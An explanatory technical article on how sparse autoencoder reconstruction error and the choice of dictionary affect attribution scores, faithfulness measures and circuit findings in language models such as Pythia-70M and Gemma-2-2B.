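# How reconstruction error and the choice of dictionary affect attribution to sparse autoencoder latents

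## How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation and how its parts receive credit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites an internal vector of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because the learned directions are often easier to interpret than single neurons. They then estimate how much each direction contributes to a given behavior, such as a model continuing "The teachers" with "are" but "The teacher" with "is". This estimate is called the direction's attribution score.

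Such a list can be misleading because an SAE almost never reproduces the vector exactly, and part of the behavior may depend on what it leaves out. Many different SAEs are also possible for the same vector, and two that do equally well on the usual measures may lead to different lists.

### The encoder, the decoder and the remainder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of blocks. At each token position, a vector called the residual stream passes from block to block, and each block adds its output to this vector. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In Pythia-70M, a small open model with six blocks often used in this research, a residual stream activation has 512 entries.

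Single entries are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it. A feature is a property that the model itself represents or uses, such as the plural number of a subject. When features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so a reading along one direction also picks up others. But if only a few features are present at a time, it may be possible to recover them by looking for a sparse combination of directions, as an SAE does.

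For an activation $x$, an SAE computes

$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b .$$

The encoder gives each latent $i$, a learned unit of the SAE, a score $p_i$. The rule $\sigma$ converts the scores into activation values $z_i$, most of which are zero. The average number of latents active at one token position is called L0. The decoder multiplies each value by the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, usually a unit vector, then sums the results and adds a bias $b$. The full set of latents is called the dictionary. Public dictionaries for Pythia-70M have 32,768 latents, 64 for every dimension of the activation.

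Designers of SAEs differ mainly over $\sigma$. The older choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive scores and sets the rest to zero. A ReLU alone does not make $z$ very sparse, so training adds a penalty and minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs of this kind on Pythia-70M, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 2 billion tokens of text. The penalty grows with the size of each value and with the number of active latents, so training pushes all positive values toward zero. If a latent's value is too small, the missing part of its contribution goes into the remainder, along with the credit for that part.

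Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and zeroes the others. This sets L0 directly, and in their tests it gave better reconstructions than ReLU at equal sparsity. However, it also makes whether a latent is active depend on the scores of all the others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant, BatchTopK, which applies the selection to a whole batch of activations during training and replaces it with a fixed threshold afterwards. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also replaces TopK with a shared threshold after training, so that each latent can be computed without the others.

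A JumpReLU SAE has one threshold per latent from the start, so $z_i = p_i$ if $p_i > \theta_i$, and zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, motivate it with a toy case in which a latent's score is high when its feature is present, and low but sometimes still positive when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets the low positive scores through as false positives. Lowering the encoder bias removes them but also lowers every correct value, whereas a threshold removes them without changing the values above it. The thresholds are hard to train because the loss on a single example is flat almost everywhere as a function of the threshold and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the expected loss, which is generally not zero, and penalize the number of active latents directly.

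Whichever rule one picks, the error term is what remains, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and therefore

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + e .$$

This identity is exact for any dictionary, even one with random directions, because $e$ contains whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The usual measure of the size of $e$ is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared size of $e$ relative to the variance of the activation. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured FVU values from 0.063 to 0.165 for public TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

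Even when the FVU is small, replacing an activation with its reconstruction can raise the model's loss substantially. When Gao and colleagues replaced a residual stream activation of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common scale, which compares the rise in loss with the rise from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well on this scale. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues report that their SAE for the layer 0 residual stream explained 92% of the variance, and substituting its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.24. At layer 3 the SAE explained 96%, and the loss rose by 0.58. This is not a controlled comparison, since the layers do different work, but the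 SAE that explained more of the variance caused the larger rise in loss.

### Measuring what a component does

Crediting a component with an effect requires an output measure $m$, a single number computed from the model's output. Researchers often compare a clean input with one changed in the property of interest. Marks and colleagues, for example, compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and define $m$ as the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". This equals the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

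The online version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the logit difference as $m$ because most effects add up roughly linearly in logits. Accuracy doesn't change until an effect crosses a threshold, and probability exaggerates effects near one. The log probability of the correct answer alone can rise because an intervention favors both the correct and the incorrect answer.

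Activation patching measures an effect by direct intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting activations during one run with activations stored from a run on another input. If a component has the value $a$ on the clean input and $a'$ on the changed one, its effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(\text{clean run with } a \text{ replaced by } a') - m(\text{clean run}) .$$

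Ablation is the same operation with zero, or the component's average value, in place of $a'$. Marks and colleagues use zero ablation when they have no second input for comparison. Patching measures only the effect of what differs between the inputs, while zero ablation also counts what they share. Zero is a more natural value for a latent, which is zero on most tokens, than for an error term, which is almost never exactly zero.

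Patching needs a separate run for every component, and a model with a dictionary at each layer has hundreds of thousands of latents, each with a value at every token position. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a linear approximation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a),$$

with the gradient $\nabla_a m$ taken on the clean input. As Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score everything at once.

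The approximation treats the measure as changing linearly between the two inputs. If the measure is flat at the clean value and changes only farther from it, the gradient and the score are both zero, however large the true effect. *SAGE* (2024) discusses this problem, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure that produce significant numbers of false negatives, which are components that matter but receive a low score. Marks and colleagues checked the approximation on latents and error terms and found it generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP (the feedforward part of a block) and in the early residual stream.

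They therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_a m \Big|_{a + \frac{k}{N}(a' - a)} \right) \cdot (a' - a), \qquad N = 10 .$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which integrates the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input. The exact integral satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at those two points. Because parts can interact, a part's attribution may still differ from the effect of patching that part alone.

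SAEs add another source of nonlinearity when researchers study how latents in one layer affect a latent in a later layer. Under a TopK rule, a tiny change in scores can move one latent out of the selection and another in, making their values jump between zero and roughly the cutoff. When Li zeroed single latents in one layer, the set of latents selected by the SAE at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases on the five public pairs of TopK SAEs. On one Pythia-70M pair, a first-order prediction that kept the original selection had a median relative error of 0.739, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores reduced this to 0.121. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose values pass through zero without a jump, the first-order prediction had an error of only 0.075 without this correction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating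 large attribution scores as a shortlist for patching or ablation, and these results make that advice especially important for TopK dictionaries.

### Dividing an effect between latents and the error term

Attribution patching combines neatly with the SAE identity. Write the identity once for the clean input and once for the changed one, and subtract. The bias cancels. With $\Delta$ for the change from the clean to the changed input,

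$$\Delta x = \sum_i \Delta z_i \, d_i + \Delta e .$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation on the clean input. Taking the dot product of both sides with $g$ gives

$$g \cdot \Delta x = \sum_i (g \cdot d_i)\, \Delta z_i + g \cdot \Delta e .$$

The left side is the estimated effect of the whole activation. The right side contains an attribution score for each latent and one for the error term. A latent scores high if its value changes a lot between the inputs and the measure is sensitive to changes along its direction. Integrated gradients over the whole activation give the same formula, with an average gradient in place of $g$.

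If the software computing these scores calculates $e$ as $x - \hat{x}$ and differentiates through that subtraction, every latent gets a gradient of zero, because raising a latent's value raises $\hat{x}$ and lowers $e$ by the same amount. Marks and colleagues stop the gradient at $e$, which treats the error term as a separate variable that stays fixed while the latent changes. The division of credit depends on this convention, which is the natural one, although the original model contains no separate variable $e$ to hold fixed.

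Because the formula contains $\Delta e$ rather than $e$, an error term that is the same on both inputs receives no credit, however large it is. A small error term may receive a great deal of credit if it changes in a sensitive direction. Zero ablation of the error term makes $\Delta e = -e$, so all of it counts.

The error share expresses the error term's part of the credit as a single figure, and there are two ways to compute it. The signed error share keeps positive and negative contributions as they are:

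$$S = \frac{g \cdot \Delta e}{g \cdot \Delta x} .$$

The absolute error share removes the signs before adding:

$$A = \frac{|g \cdot \Delta e|}{\sum_i |(g \cdot d_i)\, \Delta z_i| + |g \cdot \Delta e|} .$$

When an effect passes through several token positions, the numerator and denominator each sum over the positions in a layer. Summing over layers as well would count much of the same effect repeatedly, because a latent in one layer acts largely through later layers.

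These shares can be far from the FVU. Suppose an activation has two dimensions, and between the inputs the reconstruction changes by $(3, 0)$ and the error term by $(0, 1)$. The squared sizes are 9 and 1, so the error term accounts for 10% of the squared change. If the gradient is $g = (0.1, 0.9)$, the reconstructed change contributes $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ to the effect and the error change contributes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The error term therefore accounts for 75% of the total effect of 1.2. With the same changes but a gradient of $(0.9, 0.1)$, it would account for under 4%.

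SAE training minimizes the squared length of $e$, which weighs all directions alike, and the loss does not include $g$. A good reconstruction can therefore still leave a large error share if the error lies in a direction to which the particular measure is sensitive, so a dictionary that is adequate for one behavior may be poor for another.

The same example shows how the signed share differs from the absolute share. In dictionary A, the reconstructed change comes from a single latent with direction $(1, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 3, while a latent with direction $(0, 1)$ stays at 3. In dictionary B, the latent with direction $(0, 1)$ falls from 3 on the clean input to 0 on the changed input, where a latent with direction $(1, 1)$ contributes $(3, 3)$ instead. Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction and error term on each input. With $g = (0.1, 0.9)$, the latents receive the following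 credit.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of latents | 0.3 | 3.0 and −2.7 |
| Contribution of the error term | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Signed error share | 75% | 75% |
| Absolute error share | 75% | 14% |

In dictionary B, two large contributions nearly cancel. They increase the denominator of the absolute share but do not change the denominator of the signed share. This does not show that dictionary B captures more of the effect.

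Cancellation can also make the signed error share smaller than the absolute one. If a latent contributes 1.0 and the error terms at two token positions contribute 0.8 and −0.8, the signed error share is zero and the absolute share is 62%. A signed share can even be negative or exceed 100%, so it is awkward to read as a proportion. The absolute share always lies between 0 and 100%, but it is biased because it counts each latent separately and the error term at each position as a single unit. Opposing contributions within an error term therefore cancel before the absolute value is taken. Neither measure is right in general, and an error share is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

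Li's experiments contain a real case of cancellation in the activation itself. When one latent replaces another in a TopK selection, the reconstruction moves by roughly the cutoff times the distance between their directions, however small the intervention. On the public TopK pairs, latents entering or leaving the selection moved the reconstruction a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the model's activation moved. A change in the error term canceled the excess.

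To test how this affects an output measure, Li wrote predicted latent values back into Pythia-70M on a subject-verb agreement task and kept the error term at its old value. The more accurate latent predictions led to worse predictions of the logit difference, with a mean error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the predictions that ignored changes in selection. Predicting no effect would have given a mean error of 0.237. This result covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but it shows that a correct description of which latents changed can still give a wrong account of the output if it omits $\Delta e$.

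Any attribution to latents raises the questions of how much credit falls on the error term and whether another dictionary with an equally good reconstruction would give the credit to other latents. The table has a toy answer to the second question, where a researcher would find one weak contributor with dictionary A and two strong, opposing contributors with dictionary B. Dictionary B is also sparser on the changed input, so training for sparsity would favor it.

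Trained dictionaries differ in similar ways. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent represents that content instead. The latent along $(1, 1)$ in dictionary B does much the same.

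## A grammar circuit whose performance depends on error terms

A language model should prefer "has" to "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees", and "have" to "has" after "The girls that the teacher sees", even though the noun nearest to the verb, "teacher", is singular in both. Marks and colleagues used this task, called agreement across a relative clause, along with three related sentence types to test whether a short list of latents can explain a behavior. They included the error terms in the explanation, then measured the effect of removing them.

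### Building the circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the explanation for a behavior. In a sparse feature circuit, the components are latents and error terms, which Marks and colleagues obtain by rewriting each activation with the SAE identity. *A is for Absorption* (2024) credits them with the idea of adding the error term back.

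In Pythia-70M they did this in 19 places: the embeddings, and the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of the six blocks. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 blocks, they used public JumpReLU dictionaries from the Gemma Scope collection, with 16,384 latents each. Every latent at every token position is a separate node. So is each dictionary's error term at each position, although an error node is a whole vector rather than a single number like a latent.

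Marks and colleagues score each node with integrated gradients. In the example, the clean input has "girl", the changed input has "girls", and $m$ is the log probability of "have" minus that of "has". They average a node's score over many such pairs and keep the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold.

They score the edges in a similar way. If an earlier node has the value $u$ on the clean input and $u'$ on the changed one, its effect through a later node $d$ is approximately

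$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot (\nabla_u d)_{\text{direct}} \, (u' - u) .$$

"Direct" means that the gradient treats all nodes between the two as constants. The product therefore includes only the earlier node's effect on $d$ that does not pass through other nodes, converted into an effect on the measure. A second threshold removes weak edges. Since an error node can be at either end of an edge, the graph also shows which latents influence an error term and which latents that term influences.

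The circuits for the two models look similar. Some latents detect the subject's number where the subject occurs, and others detect the start of the relative clause. At the last token of the clause, attention brings the subject's number forward, and latents there promote singular or plural verbs. Gemma-2-2B also has latents that track the number of a noun phrase until the phrase ends. When a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", each model reuses over 85% of these latents.

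These descriptions are based on labels that people give latents after looking at the text that activates them. Machine learning researchers gave the Pythia-70M latents with the highest scores on this task an average interpretability rating of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the highest-scoring neurons. Nobody can label an error node this way, so Marks and colleagues infer its role from its position and neighbors, and leave it outside the labeled groups when its role is ambiguous.

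### Faithfulness with and without error nodes

To find out how much of the behavior a circuit $C$ accounts for, Marks and colleagues ablate everything outside it and compute its faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m(C)$ is the measure averaged over the test inputs, with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average value for that token position. $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which all nodes have their average values. The empty circuit keeps only what the test sentences have in common. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because ablation may also remove nodes that favor the wrong verb.

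Marks and colleagues leave the first third of the model out of their evaluation, so in Pythia-70M they measure faithfulness from layer 2 onward. They do this because early latents tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain words that the training sentences do not.

When circuits can include error nodes, about 100 nodes explain more than half of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explain more than half of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits of neurons need about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because one error node may contain as much information as hundreds of neurons, so they repeated the measurement without error nodes.

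When all the error nodes were removed, the circuit's performance collapsed, and adding more latents no longer brought it close to the full model's. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did much less damage. *RelP* (2025), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a different backward signal, reports the same contrast on the same task.

The contrast does not come from worse dictionaries for the residual stream. Marks and colleagues list the variance that each Pythia-70M dictionary explains and the rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

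| Activation | Variance explained, by layer | Rise in loss, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

On average, the attention output dictionaries explain slightly less variance than the residual stream dictionaries, but at every layer their errors raise the loss by less than a tenth as much. A likely reason is that an attention or MLP output is only one contribution to the residual stream, while a residual stream activation contains everything that later blocks receive at that position, so they all lose whatever its dictionary misses.

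Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test and ablated the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact. Removing a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even when all error terms stayed in place. So the model needs both the latents and the error terms. When a behavior requires two parts, each appears responsible for all of it under ablation, so the damage from removing error nodes does not measure their share of the behavior.

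The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpret are much less faithful than those behind the headline figures. To keep the number of labels manageable, they chose thresholds that left few nodes and a faithfulness just above 0.2. For agreement across a relative clause, the Pythia-70M circuit has 86 nodes and the Gemma-2-2B circuit has 223, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21. (About 100 nodes recover more than half of the performance on average over four sentence types, but a single type can fall well below that average.) The account of number detectors and verb promoters may well be correct, but the nodes it describes recover only a fifth of the model's preference on their own, and some of those nodes are error terms.

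### An average over prompts that succeed and fail

Researchers later repeated the relative-clause experiment on Gemma-2-2B and published preliminary results online. They selected nodes by attribution patching instead of integrated gradients, after checking that its scores for residual-stream error nodes closely matched those from actual patching. Removing the residual-stream error nodes again hurt performance far more than removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs.

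They then measured faithfulness on each prompt and found values far outside the range from 0 to 1. Most came from prompts on which the full model barely preferred either verb, which made the denominator of faithfulness close to zero. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 on two prompts. On the first, the full model scores 5 and the circuit 2.5, so faithfulness is 0.5. On the second, the full model scores 0.1 and the circuit 0.5, so faithfulness is 5. The average is 2.75, although the circuit reproduces only half of the full model's preference on the one prompt where that preference is clear.

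The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the full model's measure favored the correct verb by more than 4. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this lowered average faithfulness from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so very few prompts had a faithfulness near the average.

It is unclear how much this affects the original figures, and the researchers make no claim about them. Marks and colleagues define $m(C)$ as an average over inputs, so their formula averages first and divides afterwards. In the two-prompt example this gives $1.5 / 2.55 = 0.59$, which is much more sensible. But the two clusters are a problem for any average, including one that avoids small denominators. The filter also changes which sentences are in the sample, so part of the drop may come from that change rather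 than from removing outliers.

### Removing error nodes and restoring latents

The same researchers investigated what the error nodes contribute. The most important ones were in the residual stream at the last token of the relative clause, such as "hate" in "The girls that the assistants hate". In the Gemma-2-2B circuit, attention brings the subject's grammatical number to this token at around layer 16, and a latent for plural subjects appears at layer 18. Error nodes in the layers before this latent had strong edges to one another. The researchers suspected that these nodes contain intermediate steps in computing the plural latent.

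To test this, they set the last-token error nodes of the residual stream to their average values, except in the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept this ablation in place and restored selected latents to their unablated values. If the error nodes matter only because they help to compute the plural latent, restoring that latent should fully reverse the drop in faithfulness.

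Restoring one latent was not enough to recover faithfulness. Restoring about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 raised it to roughly 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation, while restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

This shows that the ablation had changed the values of those latents, since restoring them would otherwise have had no effect, and that much of the damage passed through them. It doesn't show why their values had changed. The restored latents had the highest attribution scores, so putting back their correct values gives later layers much of the answer directly. The researchers note that some influence may also run from the error nodes to the output without passing through these latents.

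Ablating error nodes in only some layers helped locate the effect. In the early and middle layers, removing a narrow band of adjacent error nodes left faithfulness above 0.7. Removing bands of eight layers lowered faithfulness more, to about 0.3 in the worst case, layers 11 to 18. The narrow-band results may understate the importance of single layers, because later components sometimes compensate for an ablation.

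### What the error nodes might contain

The simplest explanation is that the model represents features for which the dictionaries have no latents. A feature that stays in the residual stream would then be part of the error term at successive layers, which would account for the strong edges between error nodes. If this is right, better dictionaries should turn some of the error into latents with recognizable meanings.

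The researchers doubt this because about a dozen dictionaries in a row would have to miss something that the model needs for ordinary grammar. That objection seems only moderately strong, since the dictionaries were all trained with the same method and may miss the same things. Their training loss also doesn't measure how much the output depends on a direction. The researchers also considered weaker duplicates of known features as an explanation, perhaps left over from an earlier stage of the model's training, but ablation seemed to do too much damage for a side mechanism.

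The researchers prefer an explanation in terms of cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds up the representation of a feature over several layers. At any one layer, the unfinished representation might correspond to no recognizable property of the text, and a dictionary trained on that layer might leave it in the error term. If so, error nodes should matter most just before the finished latents appear, and their influence should pass through those latents. The importance of layers 11 to 18 and the repair at layers 18 and 19 both fit this explanation. But the repair was incomplete and took about 25 latents, where the researchers had hoped for one. The error nodes in the last two layers also behaved differently, and the one at layer 24 worked against the correct verb.

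A crosscoder could test this explanation more directly. This kind of dictionary reads several layers together and reconstructs them all from one set of latents, so a feature that the model builds up gradually should appear as a single latent with a direction in each layer. The researchers tried to train crosscoders for this test but could not carry it out because too many latents never activated.

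Alternatively, the content of the error nodes may hardly matter, and ablating them may do harm by giving later layers abnormal inputs. The model may never produce a reconstruction plus an average error by itself, and later layers may handle such a vector badly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists this as a known objection to mean ablation, along with the risk of removing variation the model depends on. If abnormal inputs were the whole explanation, the harm should have no particular direction.

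Patching gives the best evidence against the idea that ablating error nodes hurts performance only by creating abnormal inputs. When the researchers replaced only the error nodes of one input with those of an input whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, the output moved toward the other verb. A merely unusual vector should make the output worse unpredictably, with no reason to favor the verb that suits the other sentence. The error terms must therefore differ systematically with the number of the subject. A reader who had raised the possibility of abnormal inputs conceded that patching weakened it, but pointed out that they could still cause part of the damage from ablation.

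Comparing types of ablation does not settle the matter. Zero is probably a more abnormal value for an error term than its average, and setting bands of error nodes to zero did cause more damage than setting them to their averages. But error terms may also contain something that all sentences of this type share, which would be lost only when they are set to zero. In the restoration experiment, the model recovered better after zero ablation than after mean ablation, reaching a faithfulness of 1.0 with 100 latents restored in layers 16 to 19. The researchers did not expect this and have no explanation for it.

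Of these possibilities, the evidence counts most clearly against abnormal inputs as the only cause. It does not distinguish missing features from steps spread over several layers. The error terms may not even contain anything that lacks a latent, because a dictionary that gives a plural latent too small a value leaves some of the plural direction in the error term. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the outputs of earlier SAEs explain part of the error in later ones, so one dictionary can evidently capture some of what another misses. The reader also suggested splitting the error into a part that is a linear function of the activation and a part that is not, then restoring each separately, but the researchers had not yet done so.

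### Whether the same latents recur across prompts

The two clusters of prompts suggest a problem unrelated to the error term. A circuit built from average scores may describe some prompts well and others badly because the model uses different latents for them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied this problem for six tasks, including addition, logic problems and multiple-choice questions about science. They used latents only in Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with neurons, whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

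They placed a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents after each of the 26 blocks, which gives 425,984 latents. For a single prompt, only the latents that differ between the clean and the changed input can receive a score, between 10,700 and 31,100 of them. The top 10% form the circuit $C_i$ of prompt $i$. The task circuit $S$ contains the latents that appear in at least half of the circuits for 1,000 training prompts. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit:

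$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set the task circuit to zero and record the drop in accuracy on 200 other prompts. They then subtract the average drop from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks on the same prompts. A difference near zero means that a task's own circuit is no more important to it than the other tasks' circuits are on average.

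| Unit | Number in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Latents | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

On these measures, latents are much closer to neurons than to whole components. They are about as specific as neurons and somewhat more consistent, but most of the difference in consistency comes from addition, where reuse is 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. On logic and science questions, latent reuse is only 2% to 5%. If a latent must appear in three quarters of the prompts instead of half, reuse is at most 8.4% on any task.

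One task is to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names that appeared earlier in it. Ablating the 256 latents in the circuit for this task left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top latents lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A search limited to latents that recur across prompts would have missed the ones that select the name.

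Circuits of latents are smaller than circuits of neurons, averaging 226 latents per task against 2,242 neurons for a similar effect on accuracy. That advantage may not be general. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the comparison on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and Li and Subramani cite it as evidence that circuits of MLP neurons can be just as sparse as circuits of latents.

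Feature splitting could reduce reuse in larger dictionaries. Li and Subramani checked this on the three tasks with the highest reuse, using dictionaries with about 65,000 latents per layer. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition. Dictionary size therefore doesn't seem to explain the low consistency, at least over this fourfold range.

They treat the error term in almost the opposite way from Marks and colleagues, computing it once on the clean input and holding it fixed, so it never receives a score and is never ablated. When they remove a latent in an early layer, the latents in later layers can change in response, but the later error terms keep their clean values. On their prompts, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rises from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22, so more than half of the variance at layer 22 is unaffected by the ablation.

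Holding the error terms fixed during ablation probably makes the latents look less important than they are, because the error terms still carry information from the unablated run. This is less of a problem for the finding that few latents are reused across prompts, which comes from comparing lists of latents and needs no ablation. However, the error terms may contain components that recur across prompts but are missing from these lists. The experiment shows that the highest-scoring latents often change from one prompt to the next, but because the error terms are held fixed, it cannot show how much of the behavior depends on components other than those latents.

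## What the error term contains

The meaning of an error share depends on how the error arose. The three examples below show ways a dictionary could go wrong, assuming the activation has a total effect of 1.0 on the output measure.

| Fault in the dictionary | Credit to latents | Credit to the error term | Signed error share | Absolute error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature has no latent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
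| A correct latent has too small a value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
| A latent fires when it should not | 1.0 and 0.4 | −0.4 | −40% | 22% |

If a feature has no latent, the list of latents is incomplete, and a better dictionary might include the missing latent. If a latent's value is too small, the list is complete, and the missing 0.4 belongs to a latent already on it. If a latent fires when it shouldn't, the list is too long, and the error term cancels the mistake. A missing feature and a latent with too small a value give exactly the same error shares, so telling them apart requires studying the error term itself.

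*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists some broader possible explanations for the error. Researchers may be bad at training SAEs, part of the activation may be too dense for a sparse dictionary to learn, or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong.

### Errors compared with random vectors of equal size

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more damage than their size would suggest. He replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points equally far from the original activations. He then measured the change in next-token loss (cross-entropy) and the KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities.

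At every layer, the reconstructions increased both measures about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Underestimated latent values did not explain the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological and took them as a sign that training for reconstruction is a poor proxy for preserving what the model uses.

This conclusion depends on the choice of random vector. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a vector drawn uniformly from all directions lies mostly along those where activations hardly vary, and where the model may be insensitive to changes. Suppose that only 50 of the 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2 model affect the output. A random vector then has about 6.5% of its squared length in those dimensions. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so an error of the same length with 20% of its squared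 length in those dimensions would cause about three times as much divergence. That ratio is within Gurnee's range, even though 80% of the error's squared length has no effect on the output.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a better matched baseline. Heimersheim's earlier experiments had used directions computed by subtracting the original activation, which Lee (2024) identifies as a flaw. A step in such a direction also removes some of what the activation already contained, and this removal contributes to the measured effect. The new baseline uses the difference between two random activations, neither of them the original. Against this baseline, the KL divergence from SAE errors no longer looked pathologically high.

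*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* also reports the effect of moving activations along the decoder directions of latents. Whether this changed the output more or less than the baseline depended on the type of SAE and its L0, with a larger effect at lower L0. Directions from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation, had no greater influence than those from ordinary SAEs. A latent's direction is therefore not necessarily especially important to the model.

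The reply removes the main reason for thinking that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but the errors still increase the loss by the same amount. The reply also does not show whether the errors consist of missing features or distortions, since either would probably lie along directions in which activations vary.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the possible sources of error. They model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part $r$ that no small set of directions can represent. Let feature $i$ have the value $f_i$ and the direction $v_i$, and suppose a dictionary learns only the $m$ most common features, each of them imperfectly. Leaving out the bias, the error term is then

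$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} f_i v_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} (f_i v_i - z_i d_i)}_{\text{introduced error}} + r .$$

The introduced error covers both undersized latents and latents that fire wrongly. Nobody can observe $f_i$ and $v_i$ in a real model, so Engels and colleagues use a regression to estimate the parts. They look for the matrix that best predicts the error term from the activation:

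$$B^* = \arg\min_B \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx - e \rVert^2 .$$

The regression also includes a constant, omitted here. They call $B^*x$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - B^*x$, the nonlinear error. If the features missing from the dictionary have directions that the learned features barely use, a matrix can pick them out of the activation. An encoder's mistakes depend on thresholds and on which latents it selects, so a matrix is unlikely to reproduce them well.

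Engels and colleagues applied this to public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error terms, averaged over dimensions, and explained less for larger dictionaries and those with a higher L0.

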